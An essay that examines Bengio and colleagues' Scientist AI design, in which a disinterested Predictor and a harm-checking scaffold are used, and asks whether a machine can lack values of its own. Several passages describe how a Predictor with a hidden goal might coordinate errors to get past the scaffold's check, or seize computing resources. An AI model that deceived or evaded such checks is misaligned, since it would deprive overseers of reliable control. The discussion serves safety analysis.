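A system that took the announcement as fact would have given it a probability of 1. The same method would apply to expressions of value. The data would record "I must not be switched off" as something a person or character said, which the system would need to explain, not as an aim for it to adopt.

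In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given some context. Its target is the probability that Bayes's theorem would give from a set of starting probabilities and all the data. The Predictor can answer directly or use a second network, the Explainer, which proposes further statements that might be relevant. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. The Predictor would estimate how likely the sketch is to be right and how much it supports the conjecture, then average over several proposals.

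The Explainer therefore selects which hypotheses to consider. It is a learned filter like the one Poincaré described, but it selects by relevance to a question rather than by beauty.

The third stage puts ordinary program code, called the scaffold, between the Predictor and the world. The scaffold can release an answer, withhold it, or first query the Predictor about how likely the answer is to cause a specified harm. It withholds the answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm too far above the odds with no answer. For instance, if the probability of harm is 1 per cent without an answer and 3 per cent with one, the odds roughly triple, so a limit set at doubling would block the answer. In *AI Safety*'s example, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences.

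The scaffold would also have to choose experiments, because that means acting on the world. A standard method is to pick the experiment that is expected to reduce uncertainty most. Suppose a disease is equally likely to come from a gene or a virus, which is one bit of uncertainty. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time would remove about 0.53 bits on average, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time only about 0.03, so the method would favour the first. But counting the leaves on a tree to see whether the number is odd or even would remove a whole bit. The method would therefore favour counting leaves over either test unless someone had first specified that the question was about the disease.

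### Whether the Predictor has an aim after all

An obvious objection is that Scientist AI, like any machine, has limited computing power, so it has to choose which hypotheses to consider and how much effort to spend on each question. Making those choices looks like serving an aim, in which case the system has values, however its designers describe it.

The objection is right that a valuation is involved. Suppose an estimate based on a single proposal from the Explainer typically misses the Predictor's long-run average by 20 percentage points. If the misses are independent, averaging 4 estimates reduces the typical miss to 10 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to 2. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the computing time depends on whether someone is packing for a picnic or inspecting a reactor, and Russell and Wefald's value of computation is a way to decide this. Even if a designer avoided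 ranking the questions by giving each the same amount of time, the Explainer would still have to rank possible explanations, and the system would predict badly if it ranked them badly.

Bengio and colleagues have an answer, because they call the Predictor "disinterested" rather than value-free, meaning that it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Its training measures how far its probabilities are from the right ones for a fixed set of data. Nothing that happens after it gives an answer affects its training, whether or not the answer proves correct. The Predictor can therefore spend effort on accuracy and still be disinterested, so long as it never gains by changing the world.

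Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail and publishes the answer. If the forecast is 95 per cent, depositors may panic and the bank may well fail, but if it is 5 per cent, the bank will probably survive. Either forecast could come true because the system made it. A machine rewarded for forecasts that come true would have a reason to choose whichever was easiest to make true, but the Predictor would get no such reward. Another option mentioned in the 2025 proposal is to limit the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the answer.

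This answer distinguishes two meanings of "wanting to be accurate": having a standard of accuracy, which ranks answers to a given question, and having a goal of being accurate, which ranks states of the world. A machine with that goal might seize more computers or make people easier to predict. The compute objection shows only that the Predictor needs the standard.

Training could still produce the goal by accident, but Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to be dangerous. To do serious harm and get past the check, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If that took 50 particular errors, each with an independent chance of one in two, the probability of making them all would be about one in a thousand trillion. Their proof is more general, but it also depends on assumptions, including that training does not push towards the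 rare dangerous Predictors.

The simple version assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. If fifty errors all come from one hidden goal, they occur together, and the calculation does not measure how likely that goal is. Bengio and colleagues reply that training which ignores consequences does not directly reward such a goal, and that recording people's statements as statements removes a main source of it. This seems a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in a model trained to please people. They have not yet demonstrated this, because their July 2026 paper states what the data preparation must achieve without giving a finished method.

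Their argument also covers only the Predictor's own possible misalignment, not people's misuse of honest predictions. It allows others to use the Predictor as part of an agent. The agent's values are then in the scaffold, where people can inspect them. Somebody has to decide which outcomes count as harm and how large an increase in risk is too much. The Predictor can limit itself to reporting probabilities, as Jeffrey thought scientists should, because other people make these decisions.

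### Four sources of a system's values

Much of the dispute about machines without values "of their own" comes from treating all values as if they had the same origin.

| Source | Example | Whether the arguments show that it is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Built in by designers | Accuracy as the standard for training the Predictor | Some standard of success is necessary for any system that learns by training, but it need not concern anything outside the data |
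| Learned from human data | A language model's sense of which theorems matter | No. AlphaZero learned to value positions from its own games |
| Borrowed from a request | A user's interest in a disease and not in leaves | Necessary for a system that answers questions and has no interests of its own |
| Derived from predicting well | The Explainer's preference for relevant hypotheses | Necessary for predicting well with limited computing power |

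The origin of a value does not determine whose value it is. People get most of their values from evolution, parents and friends, and nobody concludes that those values belong to someone else. A better test is whether the value persists when its source goes away. If a user stops asking about the disease, a system that had only borrowed the user's interest will stop working on it, while one that keeps looking for a cure, or tries to make the user ask again, has acquired the goal.

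By this test, a mind with no interests of its own seems possible, but it would depend on others for its questions. It could answer everything EVR's examiners asked and still be no better than he was at deciding how to spend an afternoon. If it were told to choose its own questions, it would need a way to rank them, which the ability to predict well cannot supply. It could learn a ranking from human data by copying which questions people find important, or a designer could write one down, as Lenat did for AM. An independent researcher, unlike an assistant, therefore needs more than accuracy.

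### From epistemic values to moral and aesthetic ones

A machine that cared about truth might also have to care about other good things. One argument for this is that kinds of value are hard to separate. Longino doubted that anyone can cleanly separate epistemic values from the rest, and a filter that selects short, far-reaching explanations would often pick the ones that mathematicians call beautiful. Another argument is that inquiry among other people requires some decent conduct. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* makes a related suggestion. It accepts that no fact can show which final goal to have, but argues that this point is much weaker when applied to how a machine pursues its goal.

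These arguments show that a mind without values of its own could behave in some ways like one that has them. A machine that needs other people's data may find that honesty helps it get that data, but it would then value honesty only as a means and have no reason to stay honest once lying worked better. The Explainer may favour elegant proof sketches because they tend to be right. If elegant sketches stopped being right in some field, it would learn to favour others, whereas a mathematician might still find the old ones beautiful and miss them.

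The case against a connection is stronger. Knowing the lethal dose of a drug helps a doctor and a poisoner equally. The Predictor could also forecast what a jury will call cruel without sharing the jury's values.

Jacob Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that a mind without values of its own would lack moral judgement. A moral judgement, in his sense, aims to be correct, as a belief does, and also motivates the person who makes it, as a desire does. It lets people step back from whatever they want and ask whether it would be good. A reward function cannot do this for a machine, he argues, because the machine cannot step back from its own reward. He adds that a value function only predicts reward, and that a system that predicts people's moral verdicts copies their judgements without making any of its own.

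Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence such as "cruelty is wrong" can be true. If it can, the Predictor might give it a probability of 99 per cent and still have no tendency to prevent cruelty. On Sparks's account, assigning that probability would be at most half of a moral judgement.

Sparks nevertheless thinks that a good general-purpose AI must be able to make such judgements. Any fixed objective can have terrible results, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Satisfying human preferences is not safe either, since most people have at times preferred to keep others in subservient roles. Andreas Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, similarly assumes that an autonomous being guides its behaviour by reflection, which involves judging what is worth doing. Both describe what a machine would need to act well or govern itself, but a machine could be highly intelligent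 without being able to do either. Scientist AI's designers want one that leaves such judgements to people.

Sparks's argument still bears on their plan, because the people who write the scaffold must define harm in advance. They may forget something, as Midas did, and a Predictor with no moral judgement of its own would have no reason to object.
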